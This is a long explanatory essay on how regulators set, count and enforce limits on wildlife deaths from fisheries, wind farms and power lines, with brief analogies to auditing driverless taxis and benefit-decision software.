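Oregon State University's *Study finds reduction in seabird bycatch since 2002* (2019) reports that fishers first approached scientists in the late 1990s out of concern for their livelihoods. Birds were also stealing their bait. In 1999 and 2000 the researchers tested seven measures to reduce bycatch, most of them fishers' own ideas, according to *Solving Seabird Bycatch in Alaskan Demersal Longline Fisheries*. The trials used eight working boats and more than 7.5 million hooks, and included lines set with no deterrent.

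The best measure was a pair of streamer lines, ropes hung with bright streamers that trail from each side of the stern and keep birds away from the bait until it sinks out of reach. They cut the catch of albatrosses and other surface-feeding birds by 88 to 100 percent without reducing the fish catch. Boats adopted them voluntarily in 2002, helped by free equipment, and the government made them compulsory in 2004.

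Melvin, Dietrich and colleagues (2019), in *Lessons from seabird conservation in Alaskan longline fisheries*, then checked what happened, using 23 years of records by observers who had watched more than a billion hooks:

| | 1993–2001 | 2002–2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seabirds caught per 1,000 hooks | 0.086 | 0.019 | −78% |
| Albatrosses caught per 1,000 hooks | 0.0053 | 0.0006 | −89% |
| Estimated seabird deaths a year | 15,845 | 5,772 | −64% |
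| Estimated albatross deaths a year | 1,001 | 326 | −67% |

Total deaths fell by less than the death rate per hook because the fleet was setting more hooks. There was no comparison fleet without streamer lines, so other changes could have contributed to the drop. But it came as soon as the boats adopted the lines and was close to what was expected from the trials, which makes another explanation unlikely.

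The albatross catch rate on sablefish boats rose again from 2002 to 2015, although it was still only a third of the old level in 2015. Melvin and colleagues suspected that crews had become less careful once the sense of emergency had passed, but the birds may also have got used to the streamers or run short of natural food. Between 2013 and 2015, three of 178 observed sablefish boats caught 46 percent of the albatrosses. Among longliners fishing for tuna off Hawaii, seabird catch rates fell by 67 percent after new rules, and then catches began to rise again, according to *Investigating weighted fishing hooks for seabird bycatch mitigation*.

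Setting lines at night would have reduced albatross deaths further and caught more fish, but it increased deaths of northern fulmars, a common seabird, by 40 percent. An agency might accept that trade to protect a rare species, but Alaska's short summer nights limit night setting. Streamer lines also don't prevent birds from colliding with boats. In October 2019, 22 spectacled eiders, a threatened duck, died when they flew into one longline boat.

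The fleet has never exceeded its albatross limit. NOAA Fisheries (2024), also called the National Marine Fisheries Service, confirmed this after a boat killed an albatross in December 2023. The limit is now six in any two years for all the groundfish and halibut boats combined. However, only reported birds count toward the limit, and observers see only some of the hooks. In 2010 they recorded two dead albatrosses in the cod fishery, while NOAA Fisheries (2025) reports an estimated total of 15 for that fishery.

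Rare Bird Alert's *Short-tailed Albatross passes 11,000 after near-extinction* (2026) reports a count of 11,067 birds on Torishima, the Japanese island where most of them nest. Streamer lines explain only a little of the recovery, because people in Japan had been protecting the colony for decades. The limit also gets stricter every year as the population grows. Three deaths a year were about 0.3 percent of the population in 1998 and are about 0.03 percent now, and more albatrosses follow the boats.

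Besides prescribing a measure, the take statement gave fishers a reason to help find one. This worked because they stood to lose a lot and the solution was cheap. The threat applied to the fishery as a whole, so it put less pressure on the three worst boats.

### Offsetting golden eagles

The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service sets its regional limit for golden eagle deaths at zero without offsets, so a permit holder must save 1.2 eagles for each one its permit allows it to kill. In its introduction to the method, the Service attributes the extra 0.2 to evidence that golden eagles may be declining. According to Stuber (2023), the Service's rules also require an offset to improve on what would have happened anyway, last as long as the harm does, and allow for the risk of failure. The permit holder can do the work itself or pay into a fund that does it.

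Nearly all golden eagle offsets so far have been repairs to power poles. An eagle's wings can touch two live parts of a pole at once, or a live part and a grounded one, which electrocutes it. Crews can cover the parts or move them further apart. Chevallier and colleagues (2015) found that such repairs reduced electrocutions of Bonelli's eagles in France. The Service chose pole repairs because it could estimate how many eagles each one saves. In 2016 it said that pole repair was the only offset it knew enough about to use with confidence. By 2023 it was reviewing proposals to remove roadkill, which draws eagles into traffic, and to reduce lead poisoning from ammunition in carcasses that eagles eat.

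The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Leaning Juniper I Eagle Take Permit Resource Equivalency Analysis Summary* works out the number of poles for a wind farm in Oregon whose owner, PacifiCorp, was fitting larger rotors:

1. The Service predicted 1.06 extra deaths a year, or 32 over a 30-year permit after rounding up.
2. It converted the deaths into bird-years, where one bird-year is one eagle alive for one year. The total includes two generations of lost offspring, and each future year counts 3 percent less than the one before. The 32 deaths came to 220 bird-years.
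3. Multiplying by 1.2 gave 264.
4. A repair that lasts 10 years saves 0.314 bird-years per pole.
5. Dividing 264 by 0.314 gives about 842 poles, or 26 for each eagle killed.

If the repairs last 30 years, each pole saves 0.721 bird-years and the company needs to repair only 367 poles. Delay raises that number, because later savings count for less.

The survival and reproduction figures in step 2 make almost no difference to the number of poles a company must repair. In the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Resource Equivalency Analysis (REA) Technical Note* (2012), offsetting five deaths required repairing 149 poles. When the Service set survival and reproduction to zero, the result was still 149, because those figures affect the eagles killed and the eagles saved equally. The result depends on the number of deaths, the timing, and how many eagles a dangerous pole kills. The Oregon figures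 imply that each pole kills about 0.0036 eagles a year, or one every 280 years. If the true rate is half that, the company should repair twice as many poles.

Discounting also weakens the 1.2 to 1 ratio. At 0.0036 deaths a year, 842 repairs lasting 10 years would save about 30 eagles, slightly fewer than the 32 that the turbines would kill. The formula still shows a surplus because it gives less weight to later deaths, and the savings come early while the deaths are spread over 30 years. If PacifiCorp paid in six instalments instead, it would have to repair 1,182 poles, which would save about 43 eagles. The Service still expected it to choose instalments, in the hope that the results of carcass searches would reduce the later ones.

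### Do the offsets deliver?

Nobody has directly counted the eagles that offsets save, and doing so would be hard. A single pole kills eagles so rarely that a decade without a death at a repaired pole doesn't show that the repair saved any. Researchers would have to compare deaths at thousands of repaired and unrepaired poles.

*Mitigation techniques fall short of preventing electrocution of golden eagles* (2018), a summary of a review of research since 1940, reports that electrocution still kills an estimated 504 eagles a year in North America despite efforts to repair poles and build safer ones. This mostly shows that many dangerous poles remain, but Dwyer, Harness and Eccleston (2017) also documented birds dying on poles that crews had repaired incorrectly. Restani and colleagues describe repairs rated for only 10 years and the need for outside monitoring, so a 30-year credit needs someone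 to check and renew the repairs.

A harder problem is that the utility might have repaired the pole anyway. Utilities replace old poles, and the eagle act already exposes them to penalties when a pole kills an eagle, so the wind company is arguably paying for something the utility already owed. If a utility would have repaired the Oregon poles after five years without the company's money, each repair would earn credit only for those five years, or 0.170 bird-years instead of 0.314, and the company would need about 1,550 poles instead of 842. But utilities have left many dangerous poles standing for decades, and outside money probably gets some of them repaired sooner. An agency can limit the problem by refusing credit for poles that a utility's own permit or repair schedule already covers, but it cannot observe what the utility would have done without the money.

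Zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2019) reviewed evaluations of offset schemes around the world that promised no net loss of nature, and found that about a third achieved it. Golden eagle offsets may do better, because most of those schemes replaced habitat, and recreating habitat is harder than building a safe power pole.

### Measured effects and replaceable losses

An agency can require these duties only where someone has found a method that works and measured its effect. Streamer lines and higher cut-in speeds meet this condition, but painted blades do not yet. Offsets also require that one animal can replace another. For a golden eagle population, saving an eagle from a power pole in Utah makes up for losing one to a turbine in Wyoming.

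A driverless taxi company could meet the first requirement more easily than a wind farm could. It could install new braking software in a random half of its cars and compare the two groups on the same streets in the same months, as the researchers at Casselman did with turbines. Serious injuries are rare, so the company would need to drive many miles or count near misses as well. The second requirement would be harder to meet, because a cyclist the company saves does not replace one its car kills.

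## Counting the deaths that occur

Most limits apply to the number of animals that died, but an operator can report only the carcasses that somebody finds. In July 2026 a Wyoming state wildlife official, Will Schultz, reported that wind turbines there had killed 1,160 large birds, 9,152 small birds and 13,423 bats in 2025. According to *Wyoming Wind Turbines Killed More Than 23,000 Birds And Bats Last Year* (Heinz, 2026), the figures come from people, usually private contractors, who occasionally walk around under turbines and count carcasses. Schultz acknowledged that they might miss some deaths. His department's graphic calls the same numbers estimates. It matters whether the figures are counts or estimates, because a count of carcasses can easily be a fifth of the deaths or less.

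### Why searchers find only some of the dead

A dead bird goes unrecorded if it falls outside the area that people search, if a scavenger takes it before they arrive, or if they walk past it. Detection probability combines the three:

detection probability = share that falls in the searched area × share still there × share that searchers notice

Suppose half of the carcasses fall in the searched area, 60 percent of those last until the next search, and searchers notice 70 percent of those that remain. The detection probability is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21. If searchers find two carcasses, a simple estimate is 2 ÷ 0.21, or about ten deaths.

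Finding no dead animals doesn't show that none died. Each death has a 79 percent chance of going unrecorded, so if five animals died, the chance of finding none of them is 0.79⁵, or about 31 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of deaths.

| Animals that died | Chance of finding none at 0.06 | At 0.21 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 79% | 50% |
| 5 | 73% | 31% | 3% |
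| 10 | 54% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 29% | 1% | Almost zero |

The 0.06 column is realistic for bats. In a British trial by Mathews and colleagues (2013), people found 20 percent of the bat carcasses the researchers had put out, and trained dogs found 73 percent. With the other two shares unchanged, switching from people to dogs would raise the detection probability from 0.06 to 0.22.

Researchers run trials to estimate what share of carcasses last until a search and what share of those the searchers find. They put out carcasses and check how long each one lasts, and they hide others, without telling the searchers, to see how many are found. To estimate the share that lands on searchable ground, they usually model how far from a turbine bodies fall, then work out how much of that area can be searched. Crops and steep slopes can rule out much of it.

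The time between searches matters as much as the skill of the searchers. If carcasses last 30 days on average and disappear at a steady rate, about 63 percent of those that fall between monthly searches will remain at the next search. With searches every 90 days, the share drops to 32 percent, which would roughly halve the detection probability in the example.

These trials use animals that are already dead, so they don't account for those that leave the search area before dying. Mike Lockhart, a retired Fish and Wildlife Service biologist, has put transmitters on 161 golden eagles in Wyoming since 2017 for two conservation groups. *Conservation Group Sues, Claims Feds Hiding Wyoming Wind Turbine Eagle Deaths* (Jean, 2025) describes one that a turbine hit on 15 October. It walked more than four miles before it died, far outside any search area, and Lockhart found it only because the transmitter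 still worked. Estimates based on planted carcasses are therefore too low.

Lockhart has confirmed a cause of death for 29 of his eagles, about half of them killed at wind farms. Another 46 have disappeared, and he suspects turbines in eight cases because the birds were flying normally, and their transmitters had good batteries, until the signals stopped near turbines. His sample consists of healthy eagles caught in wind farm country, so it cannot give a death rate for the whole state, but it does show that some turbine deaths leave nothing for a searcher to find.

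### From carcasses to a test of compliance

Two free programs from the US Geological Survey do most of this arithmetic for wind farms. GenEst, released in 2018, suits sites where searchers find a reasonable number of carcasses. It uses the trial results to calculate a detection probability for each carcass found, based on its size, the season and the search schedule. A carcass with a detection probability of 0.25 counts as four deaths, because searchers probably missed three others like it. The program repeats the calculation many times with slightly different inputs to produce a range.

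That method fails when searchers find nothing, because zero divided by any detection probability is still zero. Evidence of Absence, first released in 2014, is for rare species, for which searchers usually find nothing. It uses the number found and the detection probability to calculate how likely each possible total number of deaths is. An agency can then calculate the probability that the operator has exceeded its limit.

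Whether an operator has exceeded its permit depends on how sure the agency wants to be that its estimate covers the true number of deaths. If a permit allows ten deaths and searchers find two carcasses at a detection probability of 0.21, this kind of calculation gives at least an even chance that ten or fewer animals died, using a starting assumption that slightly favors low totals. To be 80 percent sure of covering the true total, the agency would have to assume about 16 deaths. The operator has therefore complied under a 50 percent rule but not under an 80 percent rule. The Fish and Wildlife Service has generally used the 50 percent level for bats on the mainland, while the agencies in Hawaii use 80 percent for the endangered Hawaiian hoary bat.

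Dalthorp and Huso (2015), the statisticians behind both programs, proposed two tests for long permits. One compares the estimated deaths so far with the limit for the whole term. The other compares recent deaths per year with the rate the permit assumed, so an operator that is killing too many bats in year four finds out before using up its 30-year allowance.

An 80 percent rule also rewards good searching, as the cautious percentile in the collision model does, because poor searching raises the number of deaths the agency must assume. Under a rule based on the raw count, an operator can lower its reported deaths by searching less. The Service chose a raw count for its general eagle permits.

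### Site staff and the eagle permit

Before 2024, eagle permits longer than five years required independent monitors. The Service first proposed to replace them with its own monitoring, paid for by permit fees. After companies and others commented on the cost, it left the job to the people who already maintain the turbines. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *General Permit Conditions* (2024) set out what they must do:

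- train to recognise eagle remains, and stay alert for them while working;
- visit every turbine at least once every three months, and scan the ground within 40 metres that is visible from the turbine's pad;
- report each dead or injured eagle online within two weeks, with photographs and coordinates;
- treat the remains of any large bird that they cannot identify as an eagle until someone proves otherwise.

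The last rule is good because it counts doubtful identifications against the operator. But the search covers too little ground. A modern blade can easily be 48 metres long, so a 40-metre scan covers only about 70 percent of the ground under the rotor, even with a clear view, and a blade can throw a bird well beyond that.

The permit requires extra precautions once three eagles of one species are found, and the operator loses the right to renew once four are found. Neither threshold is corrected for eagles that are missed. If the detection probability were 0.21, a wind farm that killed ten golden eagles in five years would have a 35 percent chance of finding at least three and a 14 percent chance of finding at least four. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service calculates that a 100-turbine wind farm with rotors of this size in the Pacific region must pay to offset 1.6 eagles in five years. At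 that detection probability, a farm that killed six times as many eagles as it paid for would probably keep its right to renew. Eagles are large and their feathers last for months, so the true detection probability may be higher, but the permit does not require the operator to measure it.

Better searching by the government would not necessarily change the outcome. Under eCFR's *Permits for incidental take of eagles by wind energy projects*, the official online text of the regulation, eagles that the Service finds on its own visits do not count toward the thresholds of three or four unless the operator's staff also found them or probably would have. This rule is consistent because the Service set the thresholds for a certain kind of search, and a more thorough search would make an ordinary wind farm look dangerous. Correcting both counts for detection would have been fairer.

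Several commenters warned that maintenance staff would find too few carcasses to be useful, or would hide what they found. The Service replied, reasonably, that the searches only have to work across all general permits combined. If 224 wind farms each killed 1.5 eagles in five years, staff with a 21 percent chance of finding each carcass would find about 70, enough to estimate the total to within roughly 20 percent. But the Service can make this estimate only if it knows the detection probability. It has said that it may spend part of the permit fees on validating the method, which would be a good use of them.

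The Service relies on criminal penalties for false reports and expects deliberate under-reporting to be rare. It said independent monitors had proved impracticable at some sites, where a wind farm leases land from many owners and some of them do not want strangers searching it. Individual permits usually carry stricter monitoring, and the Service can still require independent monitors where it doubts an operator's compliance. In *Final Incidental Take Rule Offers Eagle Populations Stability*, American Bird Conservancy welcomed the 2024 rule overall but wanted more independent monitoring and more open data.

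### Power lines

Utilities discover most dead birds by accident. A crew may find a body under a pole while repairing an outage the bird caused by touching two wires, or a rancher may see one and call. Many electrocutions cause no power failure, and no federal law requires scheduled searches of the lines, so utilities cannot calculate a detection probability.

Deliberate surveys find many more deaths. Thomason and colleagues (2023) collected 410 dead birds along 196 kilometres of line in four western states, or about two per kilometre. Nobody can scale this rate up to the national grid, because deaths cluster on a minority of lines. The team could establish a cause of death for 175 of the birds, and about two thirds of those had been shot. This is awkward for the general permit because the Service generally assumes that a power line killed any eagle found dead near it, unless an examination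 or other evidence points elsewhere. That presumption is sensible where nobody is likely to pay for a laboratory examination, but it can mean that a crew rebuilds 13 safe poles after someone shoots an eagle.

Under the general permit for power lines, crews are asked to look for remains while they work, which improves reporting but doesn't make it systematic. The Service concedes that voluntary reports of dead eagles are unreliable. In 2024 it dropped a rule for local eagle populations that had used unauthorised deaths, because its records of where such deaths happen are too sparse and biased. It therefore relies on birds with transmitters to estimate how many eagles die from electrocution. Wind farm permits don't provide the missing data either, since a general permit for turbines does not cover deaths on the power lines that serve them (U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, *Eagle Take Permitting*,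 2026).

### Observers and cameras on fishing boats

When a turtle drowns on a longline, the crew throws it back, so there is no carcass on the ground to search for. Unless someone on the boat records the death, no evidence of it remains. Fisheries agencies therefore put trained observers on a share of trips. The shares below are typical or target figures.

| Fishery | Share of fishing observed |
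|---|---|
| Hawaii longline for swordfish | 100% |
| Hawaii longline for tuna | About 20% for most of the period since 2001 |
| US Atlantic longline for tuna and swordfish | 8% |
| International longline fleets in the western and central Pacific | 5% |
| US shrimp trawlers in the south-east | About 2% |

To estimate total deaths, the agency divides the number observers saw by the share of fishing they watched. If they watched 20 percent of the hooks and saw three dead turtles, the fleet probably killed about 15. The share watched is also the chance that observers see any given death. If 15 turtles died independently of each other, observers would have a 4 percent chance of seeing none of the deaths at 20 percent coverage, a 46 percent chance at 5 percent coverage and a 74 percent chance at 2 percent. Babcock, Pikitch and Hudson (2003) recommended watching at least 20 percent of fishing for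 common species and 50 percent for rare ones. Few fisheries reach 50 percent, because an observer costs hundreds of dollars a day.

Dividing by coverage also assumes that observed trips are like the others, and often they aren't. Demarest (2019), an economist at the National Marine Fisheries Service, compared trips by the same New England boats with and without an observer and found that they differed consistently in length, catch and earnings. A skipper with an observer aboard may avoid a place where he expects to catch porpoises. Observing more trips reduces random error but not this bias, unless every trip is observed.

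Cameras are a cheaper way to cover every trip. In Australia's tuna longline fishery, cameras have recorded every haul since 2015, and reviewers check at least 10 percent of the footage against the skipper's logbook. The skipper doesn't know which hauls they will check, so he has a reason to log all of them accurately. Emery and colleagues (2019) found that Australian crews reported significantly more discarded fish and more encounters with protected species after the cameras were installed. New Zealand began fitting cameras across its inshore fleet in 2023, and the government later reported that logbook records of albatross captures had risen about three and a half times and those of dolphin captures nearly seven times. Dolphin captures are rare, so the second figure is imprecise. The obvious explanation for the increases is that crews had been leaving animals out of their logbooks, since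 actual captures are unlikely to have jumped just as the cameras arrived.

Crews sometimes under-report deaths unintentionally. In a trial on Danish gillnet boats, Kindt-Larsen and colleagues (2012) found that cameras recorded porpoises that were missing from the logbooks. In many cases, the bodies had dropped out of the net before reaching the deck, and the crew, busy with the fish, had not seen them. A camera pointed at the deck would also miss those deaths.

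Some animals die far from the boat. For example, a right whale can swim away wrapped in rope and die months later. Because scientists know most living right whales by the markings on their heads, they can estimate deaths from the whales that stop appearing in photographs. Pace and colleagues (2021) did this for 1990 to 2017 and concluded that people had found the carcasses of only 36 percent of the whales that died. The method requires a population small enough, and well enough photographed, that scientists can notice when an animal disappears.

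### Who sees the records

The company usually collects the data and the agency usually keeps it. In late 2024 the Albany County Conservancy, a Wyoming group that opposes wind farms, asked the Fish and Wildlife Service for its records of dead and injured eagles at the Seven Mile Hill, Ekola Flats and Dunlap sites. All three belong to the utility PacifiCorp, according to Heatmap's *A Lawsuit Over Eagle Deaths Could Ensnare More Wind Farms*. The Service found 1,166 pages, released 256 with redactions, and withheld the other 910. In a letter that the local radio blog Wake Up Wyoming quotes, it cited the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The group sued in December 2025.

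The released pages contained no data from Ekola Flats and none of the deaths that Lockhart says he reported to the Service. His reports may be in the withheld pages, or the Service may have failed to file them. The group's strongest argument is that outsiders cannot tell which. Its lawyer suggests that deaths may far exceed the Service's prediction, but the withholding is not evidence of that, since an agency might treat a company's documents as confidential whatever they contained. In July 2026 the group's director, Anne Brande, still argued that the state's totals were undercounted "big time."

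In 2014 PacifiCorp went to court to stop the Interior Department from giving the company's bird death records to the Associated Press. The company itself had found the carcasses of protected birds, including 38 golden eagles, at Seven Mile Hill and a second Wyoming site, and that December its subsidiary pleaded guilty to killing them.

Companies reasonably fear that honest records will be used against them. When the Service demanded wind developers' records in August 2025, industry lawyer Benjamin Cowan told Stevenson and colleagues that such a request would normally not worry his clients, but he feared this administration would use the data to shut down projects. If developers are right that the government has penalised some of them for deaths they reported themselves, other companies have learned that it is safer not to look very hard for deaths. Keeping the records secret doesn't solve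 this, because the agency that can impose the penalty already has them. Secrecy only stops scientists, neighbours and competitors from checking the records.

The National Marine Fisheries Service has a better compromise. It keeps each boat's observer records confidential and generally combines data from at least three vessels before publishing them. But it publishes the estimated deaths for each fishery and each stock of marine mammals, so anyone can compare the total with the limit. This would not work as well for wind farms, because each permit covers one site with one owner. An agency could instead issue permits on the condition that the yearly count, the search method and the detection probability are published. Companies would know this before they applied, so they would find it harder to claim later that the count is a trade secret.

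### Harm that leaves a trace

Counting works if a death leaves something behind and someone can measure the chance of finding it. Bats killed by wind turbines meet both conditions. Birds killed by power lines leave bodies, but nobody knows how many go unfound. A dead porpoise that slips out of a net unseen leaves nothing to count, so a regulator would have to limit something else, such as the length of net in the water.

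Serious crashes involving a driverless taxi should be easier to count than dead bats, because the car records its own movements, the victim or the police will usually report the crash, and a hospital may have its own record. The regulator can then compare these lists to estimate how many crashes are missing from all of them. Wrongful refusals by software that decides housing benefit applications are harder to detect, as porpoise deaths are. The applicant may never learn that the decision was a mistake, and the refusal looks the same in the file as a correct one. The regulator can adapt the planted-carcass method by submitting test applications whose right answers it knows, then measuring how often the software gets them wrong and how many of those errors the operator's own checks detect. The operator must not know which applications are tests, just as the searchers under a turbine don't know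 where the carcasses are.

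## Acting when the limit is reached or the permit is ignored

When an agency finds that too many animals have died, it must act. US wildlife law provides several responses, which differ mainly in who has to stop and how quickly.

| Response | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | The activity stops automatically | Turtles caught by Hawaii's swordfish boats |
| Renewed consultation | Agencies reassess the activity, which usually continues | Turtles caught by Hawaii's tuna boats |
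| Stepwise conditions | Precautions or offsets increase at agreed thresholds | Bats at a wind farm on Oahu |
| Reduction plan | The agency must write stricter rules for an industry | Right whales caught in lobster gear |
| Court action | Prosecutors or private groups sue | Eagles killed by wind companies without permits |

### A hard cap on turtles in Hawaii

Some Hawaiian boats fish for swordfish with longlines set near the surface, where loggerhead and leatherback turtles also feed. The fishery closed in 2001 after conservation groups sued. The National Marine Fisheries Service reopened it in 2004 on the condition that crews use large circle hooks, whose points turn inward, and bait them with fish instead of squid. An observer sailed on every trip. If the fleet caught 17 loggerheads or 16 leatherbacks in a year, dead or alive, the whole fishery closed until January.

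Gilman and colleagues (2007) found that the hooks and bait cut the catch rate by 90 percent for loggerheads and 83 percent for leatherbacks, with no loss of swordfish. The fleet still reached a cap several times. It closed on 20 March 2006 because of loggerheads, in November 2011 because of leatherbacks, and on 19 March 2019 because of loggerheads again.

Between those closures, the agency and its critics fought over the loggerhead cap. The agency raised it to 46 in 2010, returned it to 17 in a 2011 settlement, and raised it to 34 in 2012. In December 2017 a federal appeals court held that the agency had not justified its finding that the higher catch was safe, because the agency's own model predicted that the loggerheads would decline. A settlement then closed the fishery from May through December 2018 and restored the cap of 17.

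Chance plays a large part in whether a small cap closes a fishery. Suppose the cap is 17 loggerheads. If a fleet catches 12 in an average year and the catches are independent of each other, it will reach the cap in about one year in ten without anyone becoming careless. If it averages 17, it will close in about half of all years. An agency that wants closures to be rare has to set the cap well above the number it expects, and it can do that only if the population can withstand the higher number.

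A shared cap also gives a skipper little reason to be careful and a good reason to fish early in the year, because other boats can use up the allowance. Closures can move the harm elsewhere. Rausser and colleagues (2009) estimated that the 2001 to 2004 closure led foreign fleets to catch about 2,900 more turtles, as American buyers turned to imported swordfish. The estimate assumes that those fleets fished more to meet the demand, which is hard to prove.

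In September 2020 the agency dropped the fleet's loggerhead cap, kept its cap of 16 leatherbacks, and limited each trip to five loggerheads or two leatherbacks. A boat that reaches either trip limit must stop fishing and return to port, and one that does so twice in a year cannot fish for swordfish for the rest of that year. Trip limits put pressure on the skippers who catch the turtles, but they don't cap the total. The only overall number left for loggerheads is in the fishery's incidental take statement, and exceeding it does not close the fishery.

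### Consulting again while the work continues

Under section 7 of the Endangered Species Act, the responsible agency must consult the Services again if:

- the project takes more animals than its statement allows;
- new information reveals effects that nobody had considered;
- the agency changes the project in a way that causes such effects;
- the Services list a new species or designate critical habitat that the project may affect.

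The regulations require the agency to start immediately but set no penalty for finishing late. In the meantime, the Act forbids the agency and any private applicant to commit resources irreversibly in a way that would rule out a less harmful alternative. A dam builder might therefore have to delay pouring concrete, but a fishing crew makes no irreversible commitment by taking another trip.

Hawaii's tuna boats, which set their lines deeper than the swordfish boats, fished for more than four years after exceeding their turtle limit. The National Marine Fisheries Service reopened consultation on them in October 2018, partly because they had caught more green turtles from one population than their take statement allowed. It judged that fishing could continue safely in the meantime, and completed the new opinion in May 2023. The swordfish boats had to stop within days of reaching their cap because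 it binds them directly, whereas exceeding the limit in a take statement mostly requires the agency to reopen consultation.

An incidental take statement protects only the take it describes, so anyone who exceeds the number it sets may be breaking the ban on take, and a conservation group can ask a judge to stop the work.

### Steps agreed in advance

Under adaptive management, a permit's conditions tighten or loosen on an agreed schedule, depending on monitoring results. The general eagle permit's thresholds of three and four carcasses are a simple example.

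The original permit for the Kawailoa wind farm on Oahu allowed it to take 60 endangered Hawaiian hoary bats over 20 years, in three tiers of 20, and each new tier required the company to pay for more offsets. Estimated deaths passed 60 before the permit was half over. The company applied for a larger allowance and received an amended permit for 220 bats, with further tiers. It also fitted all 30 turbines with devices that emit ultrasound to keep bats away.

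The steps brought more offsets and better precautions and kept the wind farm open, whereas a hard cap would have closed it. But the Service was able to raise the final limit because it found that 220 deaths would not jeopardize the species, although nobody knows how many hoary bats there are.

Steps should also respond to the pace of deaths, which Dalthorp and Huso's second test measures. If a permit allows 60 bat deaths in 20 years and the estimate reaches 30 after five years, the wind farm will reach its limit in year ten at that pace. A condition that raises the cut-in speed in year five would take effect while half the allowance remains.

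### Right whales: a limit exceeded without a stop

About 380 North Atlantic right whales were alive in 2024. Their potential biological removal is less than one death a year, but the National Marine Fisheries Service estimates that people killed or seriously injured more than 20 a year in the late 2010s, mostly by entangling them in fishing rope or hitting them with ships.

When deaths in fishing gear exceed the limit, the Marine Mammal Protection Act requires only a take reduction plan, not closure of the fishery. The plan should bring deaths below the limit within six months. The plan for large Atlantic whales dates from 1997, and deaths have remained above the limit despite many amendments.

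In September 2021 the agency issued a rule meant to cut the risk to right whales from the north-eastern lobster and Jonah crab fisheries by at least 60 percent. Crews had to put more traps on each rope, use ropes or inserts that a whale can break, and stay out of some areas in certain seasons. In July 2022 James Boasberg, a federal judge in Washington, found the rule unlawful because it would not bring harm to the whales down to the limit within six months. He left it in force and gave the agency until December 2024 to write a stricter one.

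Before that deadline, Congress declared in a December 2022 spending law that the 2021 rule was enough for the two fisheries to comply with both the Marine Mammal Protection Act and the Endangered Species Act until 31 December 2028, when new rules are due. The lobster fishery can therefore operate lawfully until at least then, even if deaths stay above the limit. The fishery's supporters in Congress have sought to extend this period to 2035.

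Maine's lobster fishers had a reasonable complaint, because scientists seldom know whose rope killed a whale and in 2022 nobody had traced a death to Maine gear. But in January 2024 a young female whale washed up dead on Martha's Vineyard, and the agency identified the rope embedded in her tail as Maine lobster gear.

Congress has never lifted the Hawaiian turtle caps, probably in part because the industry they affect is small. The swordfish fleet has had a few dozen boats at most, while thousands of people in Maine fish for lobster. A limit that can be met only by closing a large industry is likely to be relaxed.

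### The "No Surprises" promise

Sometimes a permit holder meets every condition, but the conditions turn out to be wrong. In 1994, Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt promised not to ask section 10 permit holders for more land or money in such cases. The Services made this promise a regulation in February 1998.

The permit holder's duties depend on whether the plan covers the problem. If a forest plan includes steps to take after a fire, the landowner must take them. If something happens that nobody planned for, the Services can ask for changes within the plan's existing budget and land. They cannot require more land, water or money, or new restrictions on land use, unless the permit holder agrees. The government must pay for anything further. These protections apply only while the permit holder carries out the plan properly.

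Supporters argue that operators will not apply for permits unless the agency promises not to add demands later. A lender will not finance a 30-year project if an agency can add costs at any time, and a landowner who expects new demands has a reason to keep endangered animals away. The surge in plans after 1994 supports this argument, but the promise doesn't explain all of the increase, because other things also changed in the 1990s, including the law after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Sweet Home*.

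The objection is that the promise leaves the regulator to fund any extra protection if its forecast proves wrong. Suppose a wind farm obtained a 30-year permit in 2005 to kill ten bats a year from a regional population of 10,000, and white-nose syndrome, a fungal disease first documented in New York in 2006, then reduced the population to 500. The ten permitted deaths a year would now be 2 percent of the population instead of 0.1 percent, but the permit holder would owe nothing extra. The government could pay for more protection, but the promise came with no money for it.

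The Services' one backstop is to revoke a permit if continuing would cause jeopardy and nobody has found a remedy in time. Conservation groups challenged both the promise and this rule, and a federal judge upheld them in 2007. But revocation is drastic, so agencies are unlikely to use it for a slow decline. Under a better bargain, every applicant would pay a small fee into a common fund that pays out when a permit's assumptions fail. Operators would know their costs in advance, and the species would have some insurance.

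### The permitting act of December 2026

President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 3 December 2026. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) described it as the biggest overhaul of federal project approvals in decades. The Senate had passed the bill 62 to 33 on 19 November, and the House accepted the Senate's version 249 to 176 on 1 December, according to LegiList's record of the bill, *HR 2347* (2025).

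Its Endangered Species Act title shortens some deadlines so that projects get permits sooner. It also lets states take over consultation from the Services. Senators amended this part in November, according to ENR and EPW Democrats' *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment*. If a state does this inadequately, the Secretary must take consultation back. An applicant can also choose to have the federal agency consult the Secretary even where the state has taken over. This protects a developer from a slow or hostile state, but also lets the developer choose the reviewer likely to ask for less.

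The provisions on "project certainty" matter more for permits that already exist. Under section 1401, as the Senate amended it in November, a federal agency may not revoke, alter or reopen the permits of a project that holds every federal permit it needs, unless an exception applies. Earthjustice (2026), an environmental law group that opposed the bill, lists several exceptions in its analysis of the amendment:

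- An agency may act in response to a court decision.
- It may act to prevent "immediate, specific, urgent, substantial, and proximate harm", including harm to human health or the environment, but its response must be narrowly tailored to that harm.
- It may take actions "pursuant to any applicable law or regulation".

A separate clause preserves every agency's authority under any applicable law, compact or treaty. An agency that interferes with a project without a valid exception may have to pay the developer. According to the Democrats' summary, the developer must prove bad faith to collect additional damages.

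Critics call the results "forever permits". Earthjustice argues that a future administration could not reconsider even some illegally granted permits, because nobody can challenge certain kinds of approval in court. In *The Managers’ Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act*, Bookbinder (2026) expects agencies not to try, since they could owe billions of dollars if they failed to prove that an exception applied. A group of legal scholars told the House in *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026) that projects could also escape future pollution standards.

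Supporters see section 1401 as a response to recent events. Their main examples, Jaramillo reports in *When “No Permit Needed” Becomes Permanent* (2026), are the administration's cancellation of the approved Lava Ridge wind farm and its orders to stop work on offshore wind farms that had all their permits. C2ES Action, a group that promotes clean energy, argues in a letter to congressional leaders, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), that the bill would bring investment in clean power and lower carbon emissions, but concedes that state attorneys general had raised "hard questions" about section 1401.

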